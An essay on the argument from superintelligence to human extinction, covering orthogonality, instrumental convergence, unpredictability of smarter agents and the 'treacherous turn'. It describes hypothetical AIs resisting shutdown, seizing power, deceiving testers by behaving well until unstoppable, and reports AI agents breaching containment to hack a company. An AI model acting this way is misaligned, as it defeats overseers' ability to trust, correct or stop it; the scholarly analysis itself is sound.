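# Does greater intelligence imply threatening intentions? The argument from superintelligence to human extinction

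## The argument and the terms it uses

The argument from superintelligence to human extinction is debated in the philosophy and safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Its defenders hold that a machine far more intelligent than people would come to threaten them, and many add that the more intelligent party has tended to dominate in nature and history. Critics reply that nobody can tell what such a machine would want, or that intelligence does not imply a wish to dominate, and conclude that the fear is baseless.

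The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) traces the outcry to a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, which drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, has estimated 10% to 20%. Credentials will not settle the dispute, since Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, is not worried "at all", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

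### Five steps from intelligence to extinction

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems come to surpass humans in intelligence.
2. These systems have goals of their own.
3. Their goals conflict with human goals, or make power over humans useful.
4. The systems prevail.
5. Humans die out.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) traces the argument to the mathematician I. J. Good, writing in 1965, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument usually starts with an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that can improve its own design gets better at designing, improves itself again, and soon becomes far more intelligent than people.

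Intentions enter at steps two and three, which are easy to skip. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Twelve speakers used a chain much like the one above: capable systems pursue their own objectives, adopt sub-goals such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources, and displace humanity because most possible goals leave no place for it. Four speakers used a shorter chain, from greater intelligence to the ability to predict and exploit people, and from there to catastrophe. Nothing in the shorter chain explains why the system would want to exploit anyone. The second species argument infers from human control over other animals that a more intelligent AI would control humans. The version in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* also doesn't explain why the AI would want to.

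*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) also identifies many gaps in the longer chain. "Goal-directed" can describe anything from a thermostat to a system that would buy up research and build a mining empire to hold one room at 68 degrees, and only systems towards the latter end make step three look likely. Customers may not want such a system, since few people can state their wishes precisely enough to have them pursued without limit. Goals slightly different from one's own may also do no harm, since other people already have such goals. And human power owes more to the knowledge societies have accumulated than to individual intelligence, so a machine somewhat more intelligent than any person might still be far less capable than a whole society. Grace presents these as gaps that someone may yet fill.

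*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the usual picture of a machine with one overriding goal. It argues that systems that learn from human writing absorb many different goals and values, and that a flexible intelligence needs this variety to cope with an unpredictable world. This objection is stronger against that picture than against step three, because a mixture of goals can include some that conflict with human interests.

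The conclusion that humanity will go extinct also needs support beyond step four, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future, an outcome known as disempowerment, and still survive. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives three reasons why a superhuman system that seeks power might be catastrophic. Disempowerment might be a catastrophe in itself. The system might use its power to pursue a further goal that leaves no room for people, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might find that killing or enslaving people is the best way to protect its power. Tarsney does not defend the argument as a whole and is unsure how much weight it deserves, in part because aligning AI may not be so hard.

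### Intelligence, goals and intentions

In this argument, intelligence is the ability to find effective means to goals across many situations, whatever those goals are. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, also require emotional and practical superiority, but a system could presumably plan better than any human without meeting that standard.

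The word "intention" misleads people because it suggests a conscious mind that has decided to do something. The argument requires only that a system consistently act towards a goal. A chess program intends to checkmate its opponent in this sense, whether or not it is conscious. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) precisely define the intention behind a decision in terms of the agent's reasons for choosing it. They also show how an observer can infer intentions from the behaviour of language models and of systems that learn by trial and error. They acknowledge that no theory of intention for AI is generally accepted.

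An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Tarsney repeats the well-known example that you cannot fetch the coffee if you are dead. A robot whose only final goal is to fetch coffee therefore has an instrumental reason to stay in working order, even if it has no survival instinct.

Misalignment is a difference between the goals a system pursues and those its developers meant it to have. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence with the goal "make us smile" that paralyses human faces into permanent smiles, which is what its developers asked for but not what they meant. Agar (2016) retells this example in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*. LeCun said that the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed leaky containment. He may be right about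 the incident, but a system can do exactly what it was asked to do and still be misaligned.

### Malice, indifference and conflict of interest

A malicious system would have harming people as one of its final goals, and hardly anyone in this debate predicts that. Even HAL, the computer that kills the crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, does so to preserve itself.

An AI could harm people merely by being indifferent to them, just as builders who pour concrete over an anthill have nothing against the ants. Agar quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it can use your atoms for something else.

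In a conflict of interest, each side loses something if the other succeeds, so each has a reason to get the other out of the way. Goals can conflict even if they don't look opposed. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, until there is too little energy for both projects. Agar's own example of a person who sprays insecticide on ants in the kitchen is also a conflict of interest. The person kills the ants deliberately but without hatred, because they are inconvenient.

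Two sides with conflicting interests can often still strike a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a bargaining model of war to examine when they would fail to do so, and points to poor information and promises that neither side can rely on. Goldstein argues that both problems look likely between humans and AI, partly because people find it hard to measure an AI system's abilities or interpret its workings. The analysis concerns AI of roughly human ability, and a superintelligence might not need to bargain.

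Evidence that AI systems bear people no ill will counts against malice only. It leaves indifference and conflict of interest where they were.

### Must, probably, might

People who defend or attack "the argument" may mean any of three claims. The strongest is that a system more intelligent than its creators must threaten them. A weaker claim is that it probably will by default, meaning unless developers find a way to prevent it. The weakest is that it might, and that this is likely enough to justify action.

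Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closest to "must". El Louadi describes their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete, which is a very confident forecast rather than a law. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, holds the default claim. Axios quotes Christiano as expecting that, without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence. Christiano adds that most people "could die", and so applies the default claim to step four but treats step five only as a possibility. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% implies only "might".

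Refuting the claim that greater intelligence must lead to threatening intentions does not show that it is unlikely to, or that the risk is small enough to ignore. A car on a hill with its handbrake off may stay put because it is in gear or a wheel rests against the kerb. But most cars in that position roll, and a driver who thought that only one in ten did would still pull the brake.

Bostrom, who is himself worried about AI, has already given a reason to reject the claim that a superintelligent AI must have threatening intentions. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is true, a benevolent superintelligence is possible, and intelligence alone cannot guarantee a threat.

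A little arithmetic separates the other two claims. Let *p*₁ be the probability of step one, *p*₂ the probability of step two given step one, and so on. The probability of extinction by this route is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

For *P* to exceed one half, the geometric mean of the five factors must be above about 87% (the fifth root of 0.5). For *P* to reach 10%, it only needs to be about 63%. Someone who doubts every step can therefore reject the claim that extinction would happen "by default" and still have to accept that it "might" happen.

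Agar separates two claims that, in Agar's view, Bostrom conflates. The first is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence with the goal of exterminating humanity. The second is that if a superintelligence formed this goal, people could do little to stop it. Stories about how a superintelligence would outwit its keepers support only the second claim, so they do less to support the default claim than they seem to. Agar doubts that a superintelligence will ever form the goal, because Agar expects developers to correct bad goals while AI agents are still clumsy. The distinction is sound, but Agar applies it only to a goal of extermination, and a system that was merely indifferent to humanity would not need that goal to cause human extinction.

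*Big bang, low bar* (2023) uses its title as a slogan for the principle that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. Agar and Vilaça object that human beings have a finite pool of worry, and that a disaster doesn't deserve a share of it just because it would be terrible and is compatible with the laws of physics. An alien battle fleet, cloaked from human sensors and due in 2030, would also meet that standard. They don't estimate the probability of an AI disaster, and they allow that AI has some legitimate claim on people's concern. But by their argument, anyone who says a disaster "might" happen has to give reasons for assigning it a probability, not just show that it is possible.

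### The two dismissals

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence helps an agent achieve goals but doesn't supply them, and that machines have no drive to dominate because they never evolved. How much this rules out depends on which of at least three senses of "dominate" is meant.

Social dominance is priority over members of one's own group in access to resources or mates. Biologists infer it from who threatens and who submits, because access itself is an unreliable sign. *The centennial of the pecking order* recounts how primatologists used food and mating success as stand-ins for dominance, then found that aggression, copulation and access to food often correlated only weakly. Ecological dominance is one species' control over the habitat and survival of others. AI Impacts gives the example of humans, whose wishes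 tend to prevail when people and animals want the same land. A drive to dominate is a motive to gain rank or control for its own sake. According to *Whither dominance?*, personality inventories for humans often represent dominance with items about wanting control and power over others.

Position and motive are distinct even within one species. *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success*, a study of male chimpanzees in Gombe National Park, distinguishes dominance rank from the personality trait Dominance and derives the two from separate data. Rank reflects who consistently wins contests.

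LeCun and Zador deny that AI will have a drive to dominate, but most defenders of the argument never said it would. These defenders predict something closer to ecological dominance, which humans hold over countless species they feel nothing towards. They think AI would gain it through power, which is an agent's ability to bring about whatever outcomes it favours. An agent can want power purely as a means. LeCun and Zador's objection does work against anyone who assumes that a clever machine would crave rank because clever primates do.

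The other dismissal starts from ignorance. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism". He argues that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw where they would lead, so every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, is unlikely. Cowen fits the position only roughly, because his essay is about the consequences of a technology rather than the intentions of a smarter mind, and he supports alignment work and has funded some. It is also hard to hold both dismissals at once, because someone who has no idea what a superintelligence would want cannot promise that it would not want control.

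Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that "we have no idea what will happen" does not lead to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would be comforted by not knowing what it would do. This ship differs from Agar and Vilaça's cloaked fleet in that astronomers have seen it. AI is more like the ship, since companies are openly building ever more capable systems. Real ignorance about what those systems will want would undercut both the "must" and the "by default" claims, because both are predictions, but it would not reduce the probability of disaster to zero.

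## What can be predicted about an agent smarter than its observers

The strongest version of the dismissal from ignorance holds that predicting what an agent will do requires a model of how it thinks, and that nobody can have a working model of something that thinks better than they do. People who try fill the gaps with minds they know, such as other people, animals and film villains. On this view, forecasting whether a superintelligence will be hostile or kind is guesswork, but only the forecast of hostility is used to argue that companies should stop building AI.

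Few people have argued exactly this in print. Cowen comes closest, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), which first appeared on Marginal Revolution. Besides making a historical argument about printing and fossil fuels, he tries to explain why pessimists are pessimistic. Destroying is easier than creating, he argues, so destruction is also easier to describe. "Boom!" is a complete story, but an account of society muddling through needs hundreds of details that nobody can supply in advance. Anyone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will therefore grow gloomier the longer they go on, whatever the truth is. He is probably right about this bias, and it is a reason to discount vivid scenarios, but we can't infer from it how much to discount them. He also anticipates the objection that we shouldn't board a plane that might be unable to land. He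 replies that we can't stay on the ground, because the long calm that most living Americans have known is ending with or without AI. This is an argument for going ahead with AI, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, report a similar view from the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who thinks the future is "so uncertain" that nobody can usefully consider worries about advanced AI. They answer that something can be hard to predict and still be possible to prepare for. Cities in earthquake zones strengthen their buildings without knowing when the next earthquake will strike, although they at least have records of past ones.

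The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the idea that a smarter mind is opaque long before others used it to dismiss the danger, and he found it alarming. He once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". He listed human extinction among the possibilities behind it and thought there might be worse. Agar, who tells people not to worry about superintelligence, also attributes the danger to human ignorance of what such a machine would want.

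### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) presents the problem as a puzzle about chess. Suppose Garry Kasparov plays "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. A weak player guessing the next move can only pick the one that seems best to a weak player, so the guess will be the same whether Kasparov or Mr. G is to move. The belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't affect these guesses, but it still has content because it is a belief about who will win.

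Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work, explains why observers cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict all its moves. They still knew that it would try to win, because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves.

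The same entry describes an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each a probability of 5%, and RandomBlue is equally likely to play any of them. Your predictions for the two programs' next moves are then identical, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and think you would probably beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

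*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, applies this to AI through the chess engine Stockfish 17. People can't predict its moves, but they can easily predict that it will beat them. Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has the expected score

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

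where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so *E* is 1/1.316, or about 0.76.

| Rating gap *d* | 10^(−*d*/400) | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |

An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it differs slightly from a chance of winning. A score of 76 from 100 games could come from 76 wins and 24 losses or from 52 wins and 48 draws. The formula doesn't include the moves, so someone who doesn't know how to play chess can predict the result of a long match from the rating gap alone. A larger gap makes the result easier to predict, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to guess.

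As with games, some physical processes become predictable once the observer ignores the fine detail, even though nobody can find their exact course by a shortcut. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on such processes.

### What the chess analogy takes for granted

The Elo calculation works because observers know that Stockfish plays to win. Ratings summarise past games in which both sides played to win, so they predict the next result only if both sides do so again. A grandmaster playing a six-year-old daughter may be 2,000 points stronger and still lose, because the grandmaster wants her to win and has the skill to make that happen.

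Chess supports the claim that a superintelligence would probably achieve its goals, which matters for step four of the argument, where the systems prevail. It doesn't show what those goals would be, which is the subject of step three and is largely what the dispute about superintelligence is about. The lesson for step four also has exceptions. A superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because, as Arbital points out, superhuman play is impossible in a domain so simple and closed that people already know the best moves.

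In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related complaint about people who say it is enough to know a system's goals. They ask how anyone would learn what those goals are. If a "goal" is only a summary of what a system tends to do, as when people say that rabbits want carrots because rabbits eat them, then observers must predict the behaviour before they can state the goal. If the system picks up its goal in training, it may pick up the wrong one. They imagine developers training a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. The robot gets good at this, but when someone lets it out into the world with access to red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to prefer red ground. Engineers would know the goal if they could write it directly into the system, but the essay calls this a technological fantasy for the most promising kinds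 of AI.

This difficulty doesn't come from the system being smarter than people. The labyrinth robot's developers misjudged its goal even though the robot is stupid. And a patient may be right that a brilliant doctor wants to cure them while having no idea which treatment the doctor will choose.

Yampolskiy's proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable has the same limit. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. The proof may fail, because someone might predict a decision by studying the machinery that produces it, without being able to reach the decision unaided. Even if it is sound, it concerns the particular steps a system will take towards its goals, which Yampolskiy says would be unpredictable even to someone who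 knew the goals. He also allows that people's predictions can be better than chance. The philosopher Karl Popper similarly argued that nobody can predict a future discovery, because to predict it would be to make it. In 1961 everyone knew that engineers were trying to put people on the Moon, though nobody could have described in detail the machines that would do it.

Greater intelligence does hide goals in one way, because a smarter system could be better at concealing them.

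### Why ignorance does not bring safety

Suppose, though, that nobody knows anything about what a superintelligence would want. Let *w*ᵢ be the probability that it has goal *i*. The probability of disaster is then the sum of the weights of the disastrous goals:

*P*(disaster) = Σ *w*ᵢ, taken over every goal *i* that would be disastrous.

Someone with no idea which goal the system will have might give every goal the same weight. The risk of disaster is then the share of goals that are disastrous. If 30 out of 100 possible goals would be disastrous, the risk is 30%, and not knowing which goal the system will have doesn't lower it. To conclude that there is "no reason for fear", someone would have to show that the share is tiny. That requires knowledge about the goals, which on this view nobody has.

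Cowen seems to derive a low probability of extinction from ignorance by treating it as one distant possibility among many. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, tries this reasoning on the alien starship. The aliens might want to share their technology, study people, buy uranium, win converts to their religion or settle on Venus. If a hundred such scenarios get equal weight, the one in which the aliens kill everyone has a probability of only 1%, and adding another hundred would halve that. But a longer list doesn't reduce the danger. The scenarios are not equally likely or equally specific, and they are less mutually exclusive than they seem. Aliens who came for uranium might also kill everyone while getting it.

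### Why ignorance does not bring doom

The same kind of counting can inflate the risk. Alexander says that anyone totally uncertain about a statement, such as that "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. This rule gives a 50% chance that a superintelligence will kill everyone. But someone equally ignorant of whether it will kill people, rule them, help them or ignore them would give each outcome 25%, so the estimate depends on how the possibilities are divided. Alexander did not use this rule for his own estimate of 33%, which he says he reached by thinking about the question at length.

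Counting goals is even less reliable, because there are infinitely many. If the list contains only goals of the form "make as many *X* as possible", where *X* can be paperclips, staplers or anything else, and nearly all of these would be disastrous in the hands of a superintelligence, the disastrous share is close to 100%. If the list also includes "make *n* *X* and then stop" for every *n* from 1 to 1,000, and these goals are harmless, the share falls to about 0.1%, though neither list is the correct one.

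The argument that Grace sets out to question includes the claim that randomly aberrant goals would probably be bad enough to cause human extinction. Even if that is true, it matters only to the extent that goals go wrong at random. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a different reason to expect strange goals, which is that it would be easier to build a machine that wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay than one with human-like values. This is relevant because it concerns how likely each goal is, but it applies to systems whose goals programmers write by hand. Developers now train systems on huge amounts of human writing and then reward the behaviour they like, which is very unlikely to produce a desire to count sand.

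Training favours whatever goals lead to good scores, so a mistaken goal will usually resemble the intended one. The labyrinth robot, for example, ended up with a goal about the colour red. Its mistake did no damage until it got hold of paint, so how reassuring the resemblance is depends on what happens when a system gets more options. Resemblance to people is not clearly good either. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* points out that a paperclip maximiser has no interest in torturing anyone, whereas a more human-like mind might.

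Attempts to estimate the risk from a track record easily fail, as Alexander shows. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he says a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human ancestry and wiped it out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. He endorses neither figure. Choosing between them requires deciding whether a superintelligence is more like a printing press or a new species, which was the original disagreement.

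### Bostrom's three routes to a prediction

A better way to weight the goals is to ask what would cause a superintelligence to have one rather than another. Bostrom holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, but he denies that this makes a particular agent's motives unpredictable. He describes three bases for prediction: the competence of the agent's designers, inheritance from a human template, and convergent instrumental reasons.

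The simplest way to predict an agent's behaviour is from its design. If designers can make a system stably pursue a goal they choose, observers can predict that it will pursue that goal and that more intelligence will only make it more resourceful. Anyone who knows who will build the system and what they want can predict this before it exists. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggests that forecasting the world after superintelligence might be a matter of working out its creators' values. But the designers need a way to give the system their chosen goal, and the labyrinth robot shows how that can fail. They also need to choose a goal that matches what they mean. To foresee the paralysed smiles in Bostrom's example, the designers would have had to read their instruction more literally.

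Inheritance applies most clearly to a whole brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a particular human brain. The copy might keep that person's motives even after upgrades had made it superintelligent, though Bostrom warns that either the copying or the upgrades could corrupt them. The choice of person also matters, since a faithful copy of a tyrant would be predictable but dangerous. Some evidence suggests that today's language models pick up human traits from the human writing they are trained on, so a looser kind of inheritance may apply to them.

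Convergent instrumental reasons allow some predictions about an agent whose final goal is unknown. Some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that an observer can expect the agent to adopt them. Bostrom's example is that hardly anyone has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people have a reason to, whatever they want out of life, because not doing so causes trouble. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. They could guess that its superconducting cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for.

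Instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, can help predict an agent's behaviour only if the agent has goals that its future actions can advance, is intelligent enough to see which instrumental goals would help, and is in a situation where they would. Bostrom expects such predictions to become more useful as intelligence rises, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the reasons it has. If he is right, greater intelligence makes this part of an agent's behaviour more predictable. Critics dispute whether survival and resources are useful for as many goals as he thinks.

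These routes can lead to different predictions about the same system. If developers built an AI whose overriding goal was to let people switch it off, an observer who knew this would expect much less self-preservation than one who reasoned from convergence alone. The case for alarm is therefore strongest where designers have the least control over the AI's goal and observers have little besides convergence on which to base their predictions.

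### Unpredictability as a reason for concern

Yampolskiy argues that unpredictability is itself a reason for concern. He thinks it means that some standard safety measures won't work on advanced AI and that "100% safe AI" will always be impossible, although developers can still make AI safer. The law similarly struggles to deter harms that nobody can foresee. These are fair reasons for caution, but no aeroplane or medicine is 100% safe either. Impossibility results can also sound worse than they are. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that people build reliable calculators even though no general method can decide whether any given program will always behave like one.

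They then try to prove a stronger claim, that no simple procedure can predict whether a sufficiently intelligent AI would do harm. They assume that no thinker can know for certain how its own deliberation will turn out before going through it. If such a procedure existed, the AI could run it on itself and learn the result in advance, which contradicts the assumption. They concede that this rules out only certainty, since a person can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it over. But they add that with human survival at stake, the people who want to deploy a system have to show that it is safe, so being unable to tell counts against deployment. They decline to estimate the probability of catastrophe because they think nobody can see that far ahead, yet they say their argument makes catastrophe more likely. It is hard to see how they could know that if nobody can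 predict so far ahead.

Agar accepts that people cannot yet control a superintelligence. Evolution made sex pleasurable, which led people to reproduce, until they invented contraception and could have the pleasure without the children. A superintelligence might get around its designers' purposes in the same way. But Agar concludes that people should expect to solve the problem, and thinks it is like extending the range of electric cars. The best electric car of 2015 could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. It made sense to plan for a battery good for 600, even if nobody could build one yet, because existing work was heading that way. By contrast, nobody should plan for a live *Tyrannosaurus* on the assumption that someone will soon invent a time machine.

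This optimism depends on AI systems becoming effective agents gradually. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human *Jeopardy!* players in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar expects the first systems that form bad goals to be similarly clumsy. A machine built to study the causes of cancer might decide to give people cancer, but if it began by recommending tobacco and sunbeds, its operators would notice and correct it. Agar considers the remaining risk of an unfriendly superintelligence "low", not zero. A small risk can be sensible to take, as when someone goes for a morning jog even though it slightly raises their risk of dying that day.

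Agar's case has held up only in part. AI agents have arrived gradually, and developers have had many chances to correct them. But Agar expected programmers to rewrite "any offending lines of code", and a modern AI system has no such lines, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. The battery comparison also overlooks that you can measure a car's range by driving it until it stops, while there is no equally simple test of what an AI system wants. And a jogger risks only their own life, whereas the risk at issue here is to everyone.

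Testing is hard partly because a capable system with bad goals has a reason to behave well while people can still stop it. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops behaving well a "treacherous turn". Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this idea to the sceptical theists' defence of belief in God, which says that suffering that looks pointless may not be, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Likewise, if an AI's good behaviour might always be part of a plan too long and clever for people to detect, then good behaviour is no evidence of good goals. Danaher, who is sympathetic to worries about AI, argues that this could either show that the pessimists' position is absurd or give people another reason to accept it.

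Good behaviour is probably better evidence about the motives of a system too limited to keep up a deception than about those of one that could plan for years, so tests can still teach people a good deal about weaker systems. But anyone who holds that a superintelligence's motives are beyond human understanding can't be reassured by its good behaviour.

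## Whether intelligence determines an agent's goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not bring particular goals with it. This would make it much harder to forecast what a superintelligence would want. The standard example is a highly capable system that maximises paperclips, which Tarsney traces to a 2003 paper by Bostrom.

The paperclip story has two versions. In one, the system's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the other, somebody tells a system to make as many as possible, and the system may care about other things too. A factory manager told to maximize output, for example, still won't destroy other people's property to get more metal.

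### Hume, Bostrom and Armstrong

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a logically possible agent. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. If intelligence is only skill at finding means to ends, the orthogonality thesis is hard to deny, because that skill doesn't determine which ends an agent has.

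The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes that the shop is about to close will hurry only if they want something from it. If Hume was right, a system could learn every truth, including truths about right and wrong, without wanting anything new. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own, a stronger desire might outweigh them, or a very intelligent system might never form them. Engineers might also build a powerful planner that has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

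Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence* (2013), concedes that the orthogonality thesis "taken literally, is false". Some goals, such as wanting to be less efficient, refer to the agent's own intelligence, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He sets these exceptions aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

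One of Armstrong's arguments starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines asking it to design a machine that could exist and would share its goal. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent machine could have the goal of making paperclips must also think that even AIXI would fail to design one, as would a human society with vast resources and a million years to try.

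Another argument concerns an "oracle", a superintelligence that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a much less intelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI can ask which action would produce the most paperclips and then take it, so the pair acts like a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. A critic could answer that an oracle might recognise the purpose of the questions and refuse to help, but would then have to explain why nobody could build an oracle that answers questions regardless of their purpose.

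### Possible minds and likely minds

These arguments show that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. People often cite the thesis for much stronger claims. Let *I* be a system's intelligence and *G* the goal it ends up with. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- **Possibility:** for nearly every level *i* and goal *g*, a system with that intelligence and that goal could exist.
- **Independence:** *P*(*G* = *g* | *I* = *i*) = *P*(*G* = *g*), so knowing how intelligent a system is tells you nothing about its goal.
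- **Equal likelihood:** *P*(*G* = *g*) = 1/*N* for each of *N* possible goals, so training is as likely to produce one as another.

Even if any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, the two may be correlated, and some goals may be more likely than others. Similarly, a manufacturer can put any engine in a car of any colour, but sports cars may still be red more often than vans are. Even if engine size and colour were unrelated, a car would be more likely to be white than lilac, because manufacturers paint cars to suit buyers.

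*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the possibility claim and then reason as if they had established independence. The name adds to the confusion, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, so the confusion may be partly about words.

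Bostrom and Armstrong claim less for the orthogonality thesis than some of their readers do. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choice. Armstrong expects real developers to aim at a narrow range of goals, and says that for them the thesis is mainly a warning not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals. The forum post adds two reasons why intelligence and friendliness might go together in practice. Nearly all developers want AI that people can live with, and it may be hard to model social behaviour well without acquiring a real sense of social responsibility. Either reason could be wrong, but showing that unfriendly minds are possible doesn't refute them.

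If the thesis is true, greater intelligence guarantees neither hostility nor kindness. Pessimists overstate its implications when they cite it as evidence that AI will probably turn on people. It is only one premise in Tarsney's version of the risk argument, which also assumes that developers will find it hard to be sure they have given a system the right goals.

LeCun and Zador's point that intelligence doesn't supply goals is very close to the orthogonality thesis. It also means that optimists are wrong to expect a machine to spare people because it is intelligent.

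### Whether a superintelligence would rethink its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They reduce the argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The first premise, they say, is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. It includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing, as a general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The second, they say, is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, which they compare to a foot soldier following orders.

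Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent player of the board game Go. Pessimists expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. A paperclip maximiser clever enough to foresee that people might close its factory could presumably also consider whether paperclips matter.

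Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that an AI with the goal of making paperclips could ask whether it should protect ecosystems instead. But to answer, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is nearly always a mistake. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), similarly says that a superintelligence would be able to change its goal but would usually have no motive to. In a summary for general readers, Dung compares the superintelligence to a footballer who wants their team to win. Losing that wish might lead the footballer to join the other side, which would be bad for the team they now support.

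Häggström describes an exception. A stronger AI orders the paperclip maximiser to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, and if it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked Häggström why the system couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a system that saw this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have such a stable final goal.

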